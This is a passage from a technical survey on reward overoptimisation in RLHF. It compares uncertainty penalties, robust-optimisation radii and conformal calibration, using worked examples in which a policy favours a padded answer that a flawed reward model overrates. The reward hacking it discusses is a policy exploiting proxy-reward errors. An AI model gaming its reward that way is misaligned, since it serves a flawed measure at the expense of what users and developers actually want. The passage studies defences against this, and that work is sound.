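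Coste and colleagues showed best-of-n results for $\lambda=0.5$ because that value performed best, though most reasonable values did well. Using four or five models gave similar results, but using three did noticeably worse. They measured performance with the gold model's scores. As in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the gold model also supplied the labels, which rules out annotator bias.

### One formula behind the three rules

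Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. Let $p$ be a distribution over plausible rewards for a single response, for instance one that puts equal weight on each ensemble member's score. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward lower, but pays $\beta$ for every nat of KL divergence between $Q$ and $p$. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

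$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

The solution takes the same algebra as the optimal policy did. Let $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$. For any $Q$, the total equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)-\beta\log C$, which is lowest when $Q=Q^*$. Therefore

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

A very large $\beta$ keeps the adversary close to $p$, so $\tilde r$ is close to the mean score. When $\beta$ is near zero, the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. For an ensemble of $k$ models, $\tilde r$ lies between the minimum score and that minimum plus $\beta\log k$, so it approaches the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks.

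The variance rule comes from assuming that $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In that case $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]=e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, and so

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad\lambda=\frac{1}{2\beta}$$

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 1.4 and the sample variance, which divides by $k-1$, is 1.6.

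| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact pessimistic reward | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| 0.05 | 10 | −0.92 | −14.60 |

At $\beta=1$ the Gaussian formula is too lenient, because a normal distribution with this variance puts less weight on very low scores than the ensemble does, with two of its ten models dissenting. Below $\beta=0.5$ it is too harsh. At 0.25 it gives −1.8, although no model scores the response below −1. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value. In this example, the formula drops below every model's score once $\beta$ is under a third. The fixed coefficients now in common use are around 0.05, where the formula gives −14.6.

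Hahami and colleagues nonetheless recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the finer shape of $p$. Even the variance is hard to estimate. For normally distributed scores, the variance estimate from $k$ models has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, which is about 71% for five models and 10% for 201. At $\lambda=2$, a 71% error in a variance of 1.6 changes the penalised score by 2.3 points. Training will then tend to favour responses on which five models happen to agree more closely than fifty would.

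### Whether the KL coefficient can set the uncertainty coefficient

The formula $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ derives $\lambda$ from a number developers already choose, but it holds only if the adversary's penalty coefficient for moving away from $p$ equals the policy's penalty coefficient for moving away from the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues write that these "play distinct roles and need not coincide", and that they tie the two for simplicity. If the adversary's coefficient is $c\beta$ instead, then $\lambda=1/(2c\beta)$, and the developer still has to choose $c$ to calibrate $\lambda$.

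Tying $\lambda$ to $\beta$ changes the penalty in a sensible direction, since a developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the policy move further automatically penalises uncertainty more. But at the KL coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, the tied rule gives $\lambda=50$, whereas they report using values of 0.1 and 0.5. Imprecise tuning can't easily explain a gap of a hundredfold or more. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned $\lambda$ may absorb miscalibration in the ensemble, and that calibration becomes essential when theory sets $\lambda$. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so nobody has shown in their setting that the tied value trains a better policy.

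If $p$ accurately summarized the evidence about each response's true reward, the policy with the highest expected true reward (less the usual KL penalty) would be the one trained on the mean, with $\lambda=0$. Hahami and colleagues also derive, from a Bayesian reading of RLHF, a version of the formula with the signs reversed, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, under which uncertainty raises a response's score. They choose the pessimistic version to prevent reward hacking. The uncertainty penalty is best understood as protection against errors in $p$ itself. How much protection a developer needs depends on how wrong $p$ is, which $\beta$ does not measure.

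### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Five full reward models take about five times the memory and computation of one, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate uncertainty that need less of both. Each method has its own coefficient.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, train five small adapters on top of one shared set of pretrained weights. Each adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, only 1.25% as many need training. Adapters that share nearly all their weights tend to produce similar scores, which makes their disagreement less informative. Zhai and colleagues therefore stack one thin matrix from each adapter and add a training term that favours a high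 nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the stacked matrix. This norm is larger when the adapters differ in direction.

Their penalty is $\lambda(u-\bar u)$, where $u$ is the standard deviation of the five scores and $\bar u$ is its average over all responses so far. Subtracting $\bar u$ shifts every score by nearly the same amount, so it hardly affects which policy is best. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance matters more. If a reward model's scores all double, this penalty doubles too, so its strength relative to the scores stays the same. A variance penalty would quadruple, so a $\lambda$ that suits one reward model can be far too strong for another whose scores spread more widely.

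In Zhai and colleagues' summarisation experiment, a policy trained on the mean of the diverse ensemble still overoptimised, and adding the uncertainty penalty stopped the overoptimisation. They give no rule for choosing the coefficient and leave the balance between the uncertainty and KL penalties to future work.

A single ordinary reward model can also supply an estimate. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use its last layer, which computes the score as $\hat r=\hat\phi^\top e$, where $e$ is a vector of features of the response and $\hat\phi$ is a vector of learned weights. They treat the features as sound and the weights as uncertain. The uncertainty of a response is

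$$u=\sqrt{e^\top V^{-1}e},\qquad V=\kappa I+\sum_{i} e_i e_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over all responses in the preference data and $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps $V$ invertible. Suppose the data contain 1,000 responses with features of length 1. Ordinary answers, 990 of them, all point in one direction, and 10 padded answers point in a perpendicular one. With $\kappa=1$, $u$ is 0.03 for an ordinary answer and 0.30 for a padded one, so the rare kind is about ten times as uncertain.

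Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the reward error is at most $\delta u$ plus a constant. Here $\delta$ is the radius of the ambiguity set, which contains the weight vectors close enough to $\hat\phi$ to be plausible. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so for real reward models the result is more a motivation than a guarantee.

Their training method, AdvPO, scores the policy with the single weight vector from the set that makes the policy look worst relative to some acceptable reference responses. Let $g$ be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. Using the worst-case vector reduces the policy's lead over the reference responses by $\delta\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1}g}$. This is milder than penalising each response separately, which adds up worst cases that no single weight vector could produce together. For example,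 if half the responses stray in one direction and half in the opposite one, their deviations cancel in $g$.

In theory, a developer could pick a confidence level and calculate $\delta$ from it. Zhang and colleagues found that level hard to pick in advance, so they tuned $\delta^2$ instead, trying 1, 5, 10 and 15. They kept the value that held uncertainty steady late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts, as scored by the same reward model whose errors the method is meant to guard against.

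AdvPO did well in comparisons judged by GPT-4 and human annotators. On 100 Reddit posts, its summaries beat those of ordinary PPO 75% to 18%, with the rest tied. Much of this margin seems to come from the reference responses. When PPO also used them, AdvPO won by only 55% to 39%, and AdvPO without them lost to the full version 17% to 74%. On 200 dialogue prompts, where the reference responses were of mixed quality, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO by only 31% to 20%.

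In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train the reward model to output a score distribution for each response, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that one response beats another is then the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over the possible score differences. Ordinary comparison labels are enough to train both outputs, because the loss is lower with a smaller $\sigma$ on pairs the model ranks correctly and a larger $\sigma$ on pairs it gets wrong.

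For the penalty, they do not use $\sigma$ directly, which gave worse results in their tests. They measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1\sigma_2}}{s}\;e^{-d^2/8s^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two means and $s^2$ is the average of the two variances. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for well-separated ones. The uncertainty $u$ is the average overlap with up to a million recent responses. Since $u$ can't exceed 1, $\lambda$ is the most the penalty can deduct. Sun and colleagues set it to 10. At 0 the results were close to those of an ordinary reward model, and at 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

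They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on dialogue prompts and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps, compared with 49.1% after 640 steps for an ordinary reward model. With ensembles of five, it peaked almost as late, after 896 steps, but reached only 50.3% with the minimum and 47.8% with the variance rule. The variance rule used $\lambda=0.5$, which Coste and colleagues had found best, but here it did slightly worse than a single reward model with no penalty, so a coefficient tuned in one experiment may not suit another.

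In the padded-answer example, the overlap measure penalises the brief answer much more than the padded one. Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ for all three answers and the other responses come from the reference policy. The padded answer's score of 4 is far from the rest, so its average overlap is 0.06, while the brief answer's is 0.87. With $\lambda=10$, the brief answer would lose 8.7 points and the padded one 0.6. Giving the padded answer a wider distribution raises its overlap to 0.47 at most. A score far above all others counts as certain under this measure, even though overoptimisation tends to start at unusually high scores. Sun and colleagues' better win rates may mean that real exploits seldom score so far above other responses.

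### How small a change would reverse an update

Many current training algorithms sample a group of responses to each prompt and compute each response's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so a reward error does the most harm when it flips the advantage's sign. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore ask how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped.

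For a reward model with a linear last layer the answer is simple. Let $w$ be the layer's weights, $h_j$ the features of response $j$, and $\bar h$ the group's average features. The advantage is $A_j=w^\top(h_j-\bar h)$. Changing $w$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$ changes $A_j$ by at most $\epsilon\|h_j-\bar h\|$, so the smallest change that can reverse the sign has length

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

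Ono and colleagues multiply each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, which gives its worst-case value when the weights may be off by $\epsilon$. Here $\Delta_j$ is the sign-preservation radius, the largest error in the weights that cannot flip the advantage's sign. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but the first's features are at distance 2 from the group's average and the second's are at distance 10. Their radii are $1/2=0.5$ and $1/10=0.1$, so with $\epsilon=0.2$ the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. With these multipliers, training reinforces the first response less strongly and suppresses the second as strongly as it would otherwise have reinforced it.

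The method needs only one reward model and, unlike AdvPO, no access to its training data. However, $\Delta_j$ measures how unusual a response is within its group, not how far it is from anything annotators have judged, so if every answer in the group is padded, none of them will look unusual.

Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ for each batch to a chosen quantile of the radii. In one set of runs the quantile was 0.4, so training pushed 40% of responses in the direction opposite to the one the reward model indicated. With a quantile, the developer does not have to find a sensible scale for $\epsilon$. But the share of distrusted responses stays the same however good the reward model is, and better reward models should presumably be distrusted less. This did no visible harm in their experiments, where the method's advantage over ordinary training narrowed as the preference data grew but did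 not turn into a loss.

They compared the methods on Reddit summaries and a general instruction benchmark, measuring how often a gold evaluator preferred the trained policy's answers to reference responses. The table gives the summarisation results for four policies.

| Win rate (%) | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty penalty | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 |
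| Ensemble, variance rule | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 |
| Sign-preservation radius | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 |

The sign-preservation radius helped most with the smallest policy and made almost no difference with the two Qwen models. More surprisingly, the ensemble did worse than no penalty in every column. Ono and colleagues built it from three reward models, each smaller than the single model the other methods used, to keep the total size comparable. Small models judge responses less accurately, and three are too few to estimate variance well. But using larger models in the ensemble did not help the 1-billion-parameter policy. On the instruction benchmark, the ensemble beat training without a penalty, 38.3% to 26.9% and 46.9% to 42.3%, so its value seems to depend heavily on the task.

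A KL penalty was still necessary. When Ono and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold score collapsed both with and without their method. They also chose the settings for every method, including their own, by the gold evaluator's win rate, so the table shows how well each kind of uncertainty penalty can do with a well-chosen coefficient.

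## Setting the radius of a set of plausible rewards

AdvPO and the sign-preservation method both guard against every reward model within some distance of the learned one, and in both cases researchers chose that distance by trial. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which comes from operations research, is the general theory of such sets, and it offers several rules for choosing their size. A developer using DRO picks a set of plausible data distributions, works out how badly each candidate model could do within the set, and chooses the model whose worst case is least bad:

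$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\ D(P,P_0)\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $z$, $P_0$ is the observed distribution, and $D$ measures the distance between distributions. The inner maximum can be thought of as an adversary who sees the model and then picks the worst distribution in the set. The radius $\delta$ limits the adversary's choice. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that engineers use the same template in robust control to hedge against errors in a model of how a system changes over time.

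### Sets around the data and sets around the rewards

Much of the DRO work on language models draws the set around the preference data, so each example $z$ is a labelled comparison. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) does it for reward models and PPO as well. Researchers hope that a model trained on one population's preferences or one mix of prompts will still work on another.

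Suppose a reward model has a loss of 0.2 on eight comparisons out of ten and 1.5 on the other two, for an average of 0.46. Mandal and colleagues measure distance by total variation, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. At a radius of 0.2, an adversary can raise the weight on the two hard comparisons from 20% to 40%, which raises the average loss to 0.72. At a radius of 1, it can put all the weight on them, which raises the average loss to 1.5. A KL ball of radius 0.105 also allows the shift to 40%.

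In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary can change the weights of comparisons in the data and also replace them with similar ones that are not in the data. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so how much of the radius a replacement uses depends on how the developer measures similarity. That measure may not match human judgement, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns. The kind of set matters as much as its radius, because it determines which shifts training protects against. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the prompts and responses fixed and lets the adversary change only how likely people are to prefer one response to the other. *TPO* (2026) splits the set into shifts between groups, shifts between prompts, and shifts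 in preference for a given prompt, so a developer presumably has to choose several sizes.

Sets around the data give limited protection against overoptimisation. A KL ball only reweights existing comparisons, so if annotators never saw a padded answer, no radius will lower the reward model's score for it. Robust training also gives extra weight to the comparisons with the highest loss, which include mislabelled ones. In Mandal and colleagues' robust version of PPO, the adversary chooses which prompts come up most often, but the policy still trains on the unadjusted learned scores. Xu and colleagues leave reward hacking to future work.

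A set of reward functions addresses the problem more directly, because if the set contains the true reward function, the policy's true reward is at least its worst-case reward over the set.

### Radii based on the amount of data

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive such a set from the statistics of the Bradley-Terry model. They assume that the true reward is $\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known vector of $d$ features and $\theta^*$ is a vector of unknown weights. If $\hat\theta$ is the usual fit to $n$ comparisons, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$

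$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\kappa I}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\alpha)}{\gamma^2 n}+\kappa B^2}$$

where $\|v\|_A=\sqrt{v^\top A v}$. The right-hand side is the radius of the set, which contains every weight vector that satisfies the inequality. $\Sigma$ is the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ over the data, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the features of the two responses compared. $B$ is a limit on the length of $\theta^*$, $C$ is a constant that the theorem does not specify, and $\kappa$ can be zero if the comparisons cover every direction. The factor $\gamma=1/(2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB})$, with $L$ the maximum length of a feature vector, is small when rewards can differ widely. The radius is then larger, because a response that nearly always wins reveals little about how far ahead it is.

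When $\kappa=0$, the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the score gaps on the comparisons in the data. Suppose $d=4{,}096$, a common width for the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, and $LB=2$, so that rewards lie between −2 and 2. With $\alpha=0.05$, the radius is $1.9\,C$ for 100,000 comparisons and $0.19\,C$ for 10 million. An error of 1.9 rules out very little on that scale, so unless $C$ is well below 1, the formula requires far more data than most developers have.

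As in AdvPO, the set is widest in directions that few comparisons cover. Zhu and colleagues measure reward relative to a baseline and choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward over the set, which gives a penalty of the same form as AdvPO's. They also construct a problem with four responses in which a policy chosen by treating $\hat\theta$ as correct loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however large $n$ is, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

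A similar result holds for DPO. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) gives an example with three responses, in which a good one appears often in the data and a bad one hardly ever. With a probability of at least 10%, the labels happen to favour the bad response and the trained policy falls more than 0.15 short of the best available one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This happens at every positive $\beta$, so keeping the policy close to the reference policy does not prevent it. These results are a good reason to distrust responses more when they are rare in the data, but they don't establish how much more.

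Divergence balls come with a rule that has no unknown constant. In a KL ball around the data, the worst distribution gives each comparison a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ falls as the radius grows. For a small radius, this raises the average loss by about $\sqrt{2\delta V}$, where $V$ is the variance of the loss across comparisons. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the average loss extends $1.96\sqrt{V/n}$ to either side. The two agree when

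$$\delta=\frac{1.96^2}{2n}\approx\frac{1.92}{n}$$

Since $1.96^2=3.84$ is the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the radius is that quantile divided by $2n$. The rule becomes accurate as $n$ grows. For 100,000 comparisons, the radius is about 0.00002, roughly 5,000 times smaller than the 0.105 that allowed the weight on the hard comparisons to double. A radius this small accounts for sampling error but not for a change in who the users are.

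Xu and colleagues used a much stronger adversary in their experiments, setting $\tau$ by hand to values between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.005, a comparison whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times as much weight, so their formula, applied as written, would make training depend almost entirely on the comparisons with the highest losses. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, this setting raised an instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.72 and lowered a multistep-reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.34.

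Some bounds on the radius of a Wasserstein ball hold at any sample size, but they are very loose. They make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. In a space of $d$ dimensions, with $d>2$, a new point typically lies at a distance of order $n^{-1/d}$ from the nearest of $n$ sampled points, so the radius can't shrink faster than that. With 10 dimensions, halving the radius takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as much data, and numerical representations of text usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

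Covering the whole distribution is more than training needs. It is enough that the worst-case loss is at least as high as the true loss, and a much smaller ball can achieve that. Xu and colleagues use a result for radii of order $1/\sqrt n$, which holds in any dimension. At that size, the worst-case loss is close to

$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell(z_i;\theta)+\delta\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2}$$

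so robust training amounts to a penalty on models whose loss changes sharply when a comparison changes slightly. The theory does not say which multiple of $1/\sqrt n$ to use, and Xu and colleagues chose radii of 0.005 and 0.01 by hand.

### Radii chosen by testing

Developers can also try several radii and keep the one that does best on validation data. In one such sweep, Mandal and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma, an open model with 2 billion parameters, on 400,000 comparisons. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

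| Total-variation radius | RewardBench average (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 |

The gain at a radius of 0.2 is about the size of the standard error, while a radius of 0.4 lowers the score by 11 points. For DPO on the same comparisons, the best radius was 0.4 on one outside test, 0.8 on another, and 1.0 on new comparisons from the training source. A good radius for one stage of training is therefore a poor guide to another. The result of 1.0 is odd, because comparisons from the training source involve no shift to guard against. Perhaps the robust version helped there by giving more weight to hard comparisons.

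*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a network to predict a suitable radius for each situation. For an actual error $e$ and a predicted radius $\rho$, the main training loss is $q(e-\rho)$ when the radius is too small and $(1-q)(\rho-e)$ when it is too large. At $q=0.9$, the loss penalizes a shortfall nine times as heavily as an equal excess, so it is lowest when the radius exceeds the error 90% of the time.

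Guo tested the method on portfolios of 20 American stocks. The learned radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius chosen on validation data. The annual return was nearly as high, at 26.3% against 27.5%. But the learned radius covered the error only 76% of the time instead of 90%, because training also favoured small radii and profitable portfolios. Without the quantile loss, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost money. For stocks, the error is known the next day, but a reward model's error on a response is known only if someone finds out the response's true reward, so learning a radius this way would require a supply of trusted judgements.

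### An error that more data does not shrink

Every rule based on sample size gives a radius that tends to zero as comparisons accumulate. Suppose annotators who like headings compare the thorough answer directly with the padded one. They choose the padded answer 88% of the time, which gives it a lead of 2 in learned reward. The padded answer's true reward is 2 lower than the thorough answer's, so the learned gap is wrong by 4. With $n$ comparisons, the 95% margin of error on that gap is $1.96/\sqrt{n\times0.88\times0.12}$, or about $6/\sqrt n$.

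| Comparisons | Margin on the learned gap | KL radius, 1.92/n | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.0192 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.00192 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.000192 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.00000192 | 4 |

Even with 100 comparisons, the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.6, far from the true value of −2. With a million, a developer who followed the rule would trust the reward model almost completely, although it would still score the padded answer higher. The rules correctly measure how far the fitted rewards may be from those that unlimited data of the same kind would give.

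*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* adds that more data is unlikely to remove noise in the preferences either, since annotators may judge the same pair differently at different times. A sensible radius would therefore have the form $c/\sqrt n+b$, where $b$ doesn't depend on the number of comparisons. The preference data can help set $c$, but a bias that all the annotators share can't be detected from their labels, so evidence about $b$ has to come from another source.

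### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

The effect of a radius also depends on what the adversary tries to make worse. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) compare two possibilities in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They start from a Wasserstein ball of distributions over reward functions, since users differ in what they want. A policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward function, so they can reduce the ball to a simpler set. A reward function is plausible if its scores for the responses to each prompt differ from the proxy's by at most $\delta$ in total.

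Standard DRO maximises worst-case value, the lowest expected reward the policy could have under any plausible reward function. The adversary does most damage by taking $\delta$ off the score of the policy's most probable response, so the worst-case value is

$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i$$

The best policy shares probability equally among the $k$ highest-scoring responses, with $k$ chosen to maximise their average score minus $\delta/k$.

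Wang and colleagues argue for minimising worst-case regret instead. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy for the same reward function. If some plausible reward function makes every response equally bad, worst-case value is low, but regret under that function is zero because no other policy does better. AdvPO partly resembles this approach because it measures how much more reward the policy's responses earn than fixed reference responses.

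Suppose response $i$ turns out to be the best one. The adversary maximises regret by adding $\delta$ to its score, because always giving that response would gain the full $\delta$ and the policy gains only $\delta\pi_i$. The worst-case regret is therefore

$$\delta+\max_i\{\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\}-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

Wang and colleagues call the solution a water-filling rule. It finds the level $t$ at which the amounts by which scores exceed $t$ add up to $\delta$. Each response other than the top one gets probability $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$ if its score is above $t$ and zero otherwise, and the top response gets what is left. (If the top score's leads over the other responses above the level add up to more than $\delta$, the level has to rise until they no longer do.)

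Suppose three responses have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the radius is 2. The policy that maximizes worst-case value splits its probability evenly between the top two responses. Its worst-case value is $2.5-1=1.5$, compared with $3-2=1$ for choosing only the top response and $1.67-0.67=1$ for splitting evenly among all three. The policy that minimizes worst-case regret gives each response scoring above a threshold $t$ a probability equal to its score minus $t$, divided by the radius. The probabilities sum to 1 when $(3-t)+(2-t)=2$, so $t=1.5$. The first response therefore gets $1.5/2=0.75$ and the second gets $0.5/2=0.25$.

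| Policy | Probabilities | Proxy reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value-robust | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Regret-robust | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

At a radius of 6, the level falls to −1/3 and the regret-robust policy is about (0.56, 0.39, 0.06). The value-robust policy gives each response a probability of 1/3, ignoring the scores. As the radius grows further, the regret-robust policy also approaches equal probabilities. Equal probabilities may be harmless with three sensible answers, but across every possible string of text they would produce gibberish. A KL coefficient that is too large at least leaves the developer with the reference policy.

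Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward ranks the responses in the same order as the proxy, the regret-robust policy earns at least as much true reward as the value-robust one. If the scores 3, 2 and 0 are correct, for example, it earns 2.75 instead of 2.5. Full trust does better still when the ranking is right, earning 3 in this example. The theorem therefore shows that regret robustness gives up no more reward than value robustness when protection is unnecessary, but not that it protects when the ranking is wrong. In their experiments, however, the regret-robust method did better than ordinary training and the value-robust method did worse.

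In the padded-answer example, the proxy ranks the answers wrongly. It scores the padded answer 4, the thorough one 2 and the brief one 1, and a radius of 4 is just large enough to include the true rewards. The water level is 1, so the regret-robust policy gives the padded answer 75% of the time and the thorough one 25%, for a true reward of 0.5. The value-robust policy splits its answers equally between the two and earns 1. The reference policy earns 1.29 without any training. Both robust policies do worse than the reference policy because the set treats every response as equally doubtful, however rare it was in the data, and because neither objective includes the reference policy.

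The training algorithm has the same weakness. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues sample a group of them and add a bonus to the rewards of those with a high value of $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$, meaning a high score and a low probability. Under the reference policy, that value is 3.96 for the padded answer and 0.8 for the thorough one, so most of the bonus would go to the padded answer and make its probability rise faster. The thorough answer would get the larger bonus only once the padded answer was more than 50 percentage points more common than the thorough one. The method discourages the policy from putting all its probability on one response, but it doesn't specifically discourage responses that nobody has checked.

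### Estimating the radius from pilot responses

Wang and colleagues propose measuring a base radius before training. Developers sample responses from the initial policy to a small set of prompts, score them with both the proxy and a stronger gold evaluator, and add up the absolute differences between the two scores for each prompt. The theoretical radius is a total over all possible responses, so the algorithm scales it down to the size of the group it samples at each step. Unlike the rules based on sample size, this measurement can detect systematic error, because the gold scores come from outside the reward model.

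The two sets of scores need a common zero, as with an ensemble's minimum, so developers would have to centre both for each prompt and correct any difference in spread before comparing them.

The pilot responses also come from the initial policy, where the reward model is probably most accurate. In the padded-answer example, 85% of groups of 16 responses would contain no padded answer and show no difference, and the average total would be 0.64. For the policy trained at $\beta=0.5$, which pads 58% of its answers, the average would be 37. A radius measured at the start can therefore be far too small later, which is why Wang and colleagues add a term that grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

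Finally, the gold evaluator has to be better than the proxy in the respects that matter, and practical to run on a pilot sample but impractical to train against. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the gold evaluator also labelled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the proxy. This rules out annotator bias, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

The reported experiments provide little evidence about how well a pilot-based radius works. The budget that grew with KL had no base term, and the fixed budget was 40, which Wang and colleagues tested in a sweep with 10 and 20. They recommend tuning the remaining settings on held-out prompts scored by the gold evaluator, so the method needs gold scores well after the pilot.

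## Calibrating distrust on held-out comparisons

A developer can find a reward model's errors by scoring pilot responses with a gold evaluator, but still needs a rule for converting those errors into an amount of distrust. Conformal calibration is a general statistical method for doing this. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, and the errors on held-out cases determine how large the set of plausible values must be to meet that rate.

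In the split version, the developer fits the model on one part of the data and sets the rest aside. The developer then scores each of the $n$ held-out cases by how badly the model missed, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as a threshold. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at most this threshold.

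Suppose nine held-out responses have trusted ratings, and the reward model misses them by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6. For an error rate of 20%, the threshold is the eighth-smallest error, since $10\times0.8=8$. That error is 0.9, so a new response with a score of 2 gets the interval from 1.1 to 2.9. For 10%, the threshold is the ninth-smallest error, 1.6. For 5%, $10\times0.95=9.5$ rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval is infinite. A finite interval at 5% requires at least 19 held-out responses.

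The method assumes that the new case and the other nine are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. The method requires no other assumption about the reward model or its errors. Classical rules give a radius that shrinks toward zero as comparisons accumulate, but a conformal threshold settles at the size of the errors the model makes.

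Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, give a reason for optimising against the worst case in such a set. Whenever the set contains the truth, the outcome is at least as good as the worst case the decision maker planned for. They prove that no other rule has a better guarantee if average coverage is all the decision maker can rely on. Their result applies when the aim is a good outcome with high probability. Maximising average reward, the usual aim in RLHF, requires calibrated probabilities instead.

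### From preference labels to hidden rewards

A developer who has only comparisons has no reward errors to sort. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead calibrates on preference labels, then works out which reward differences are compatible with the result.

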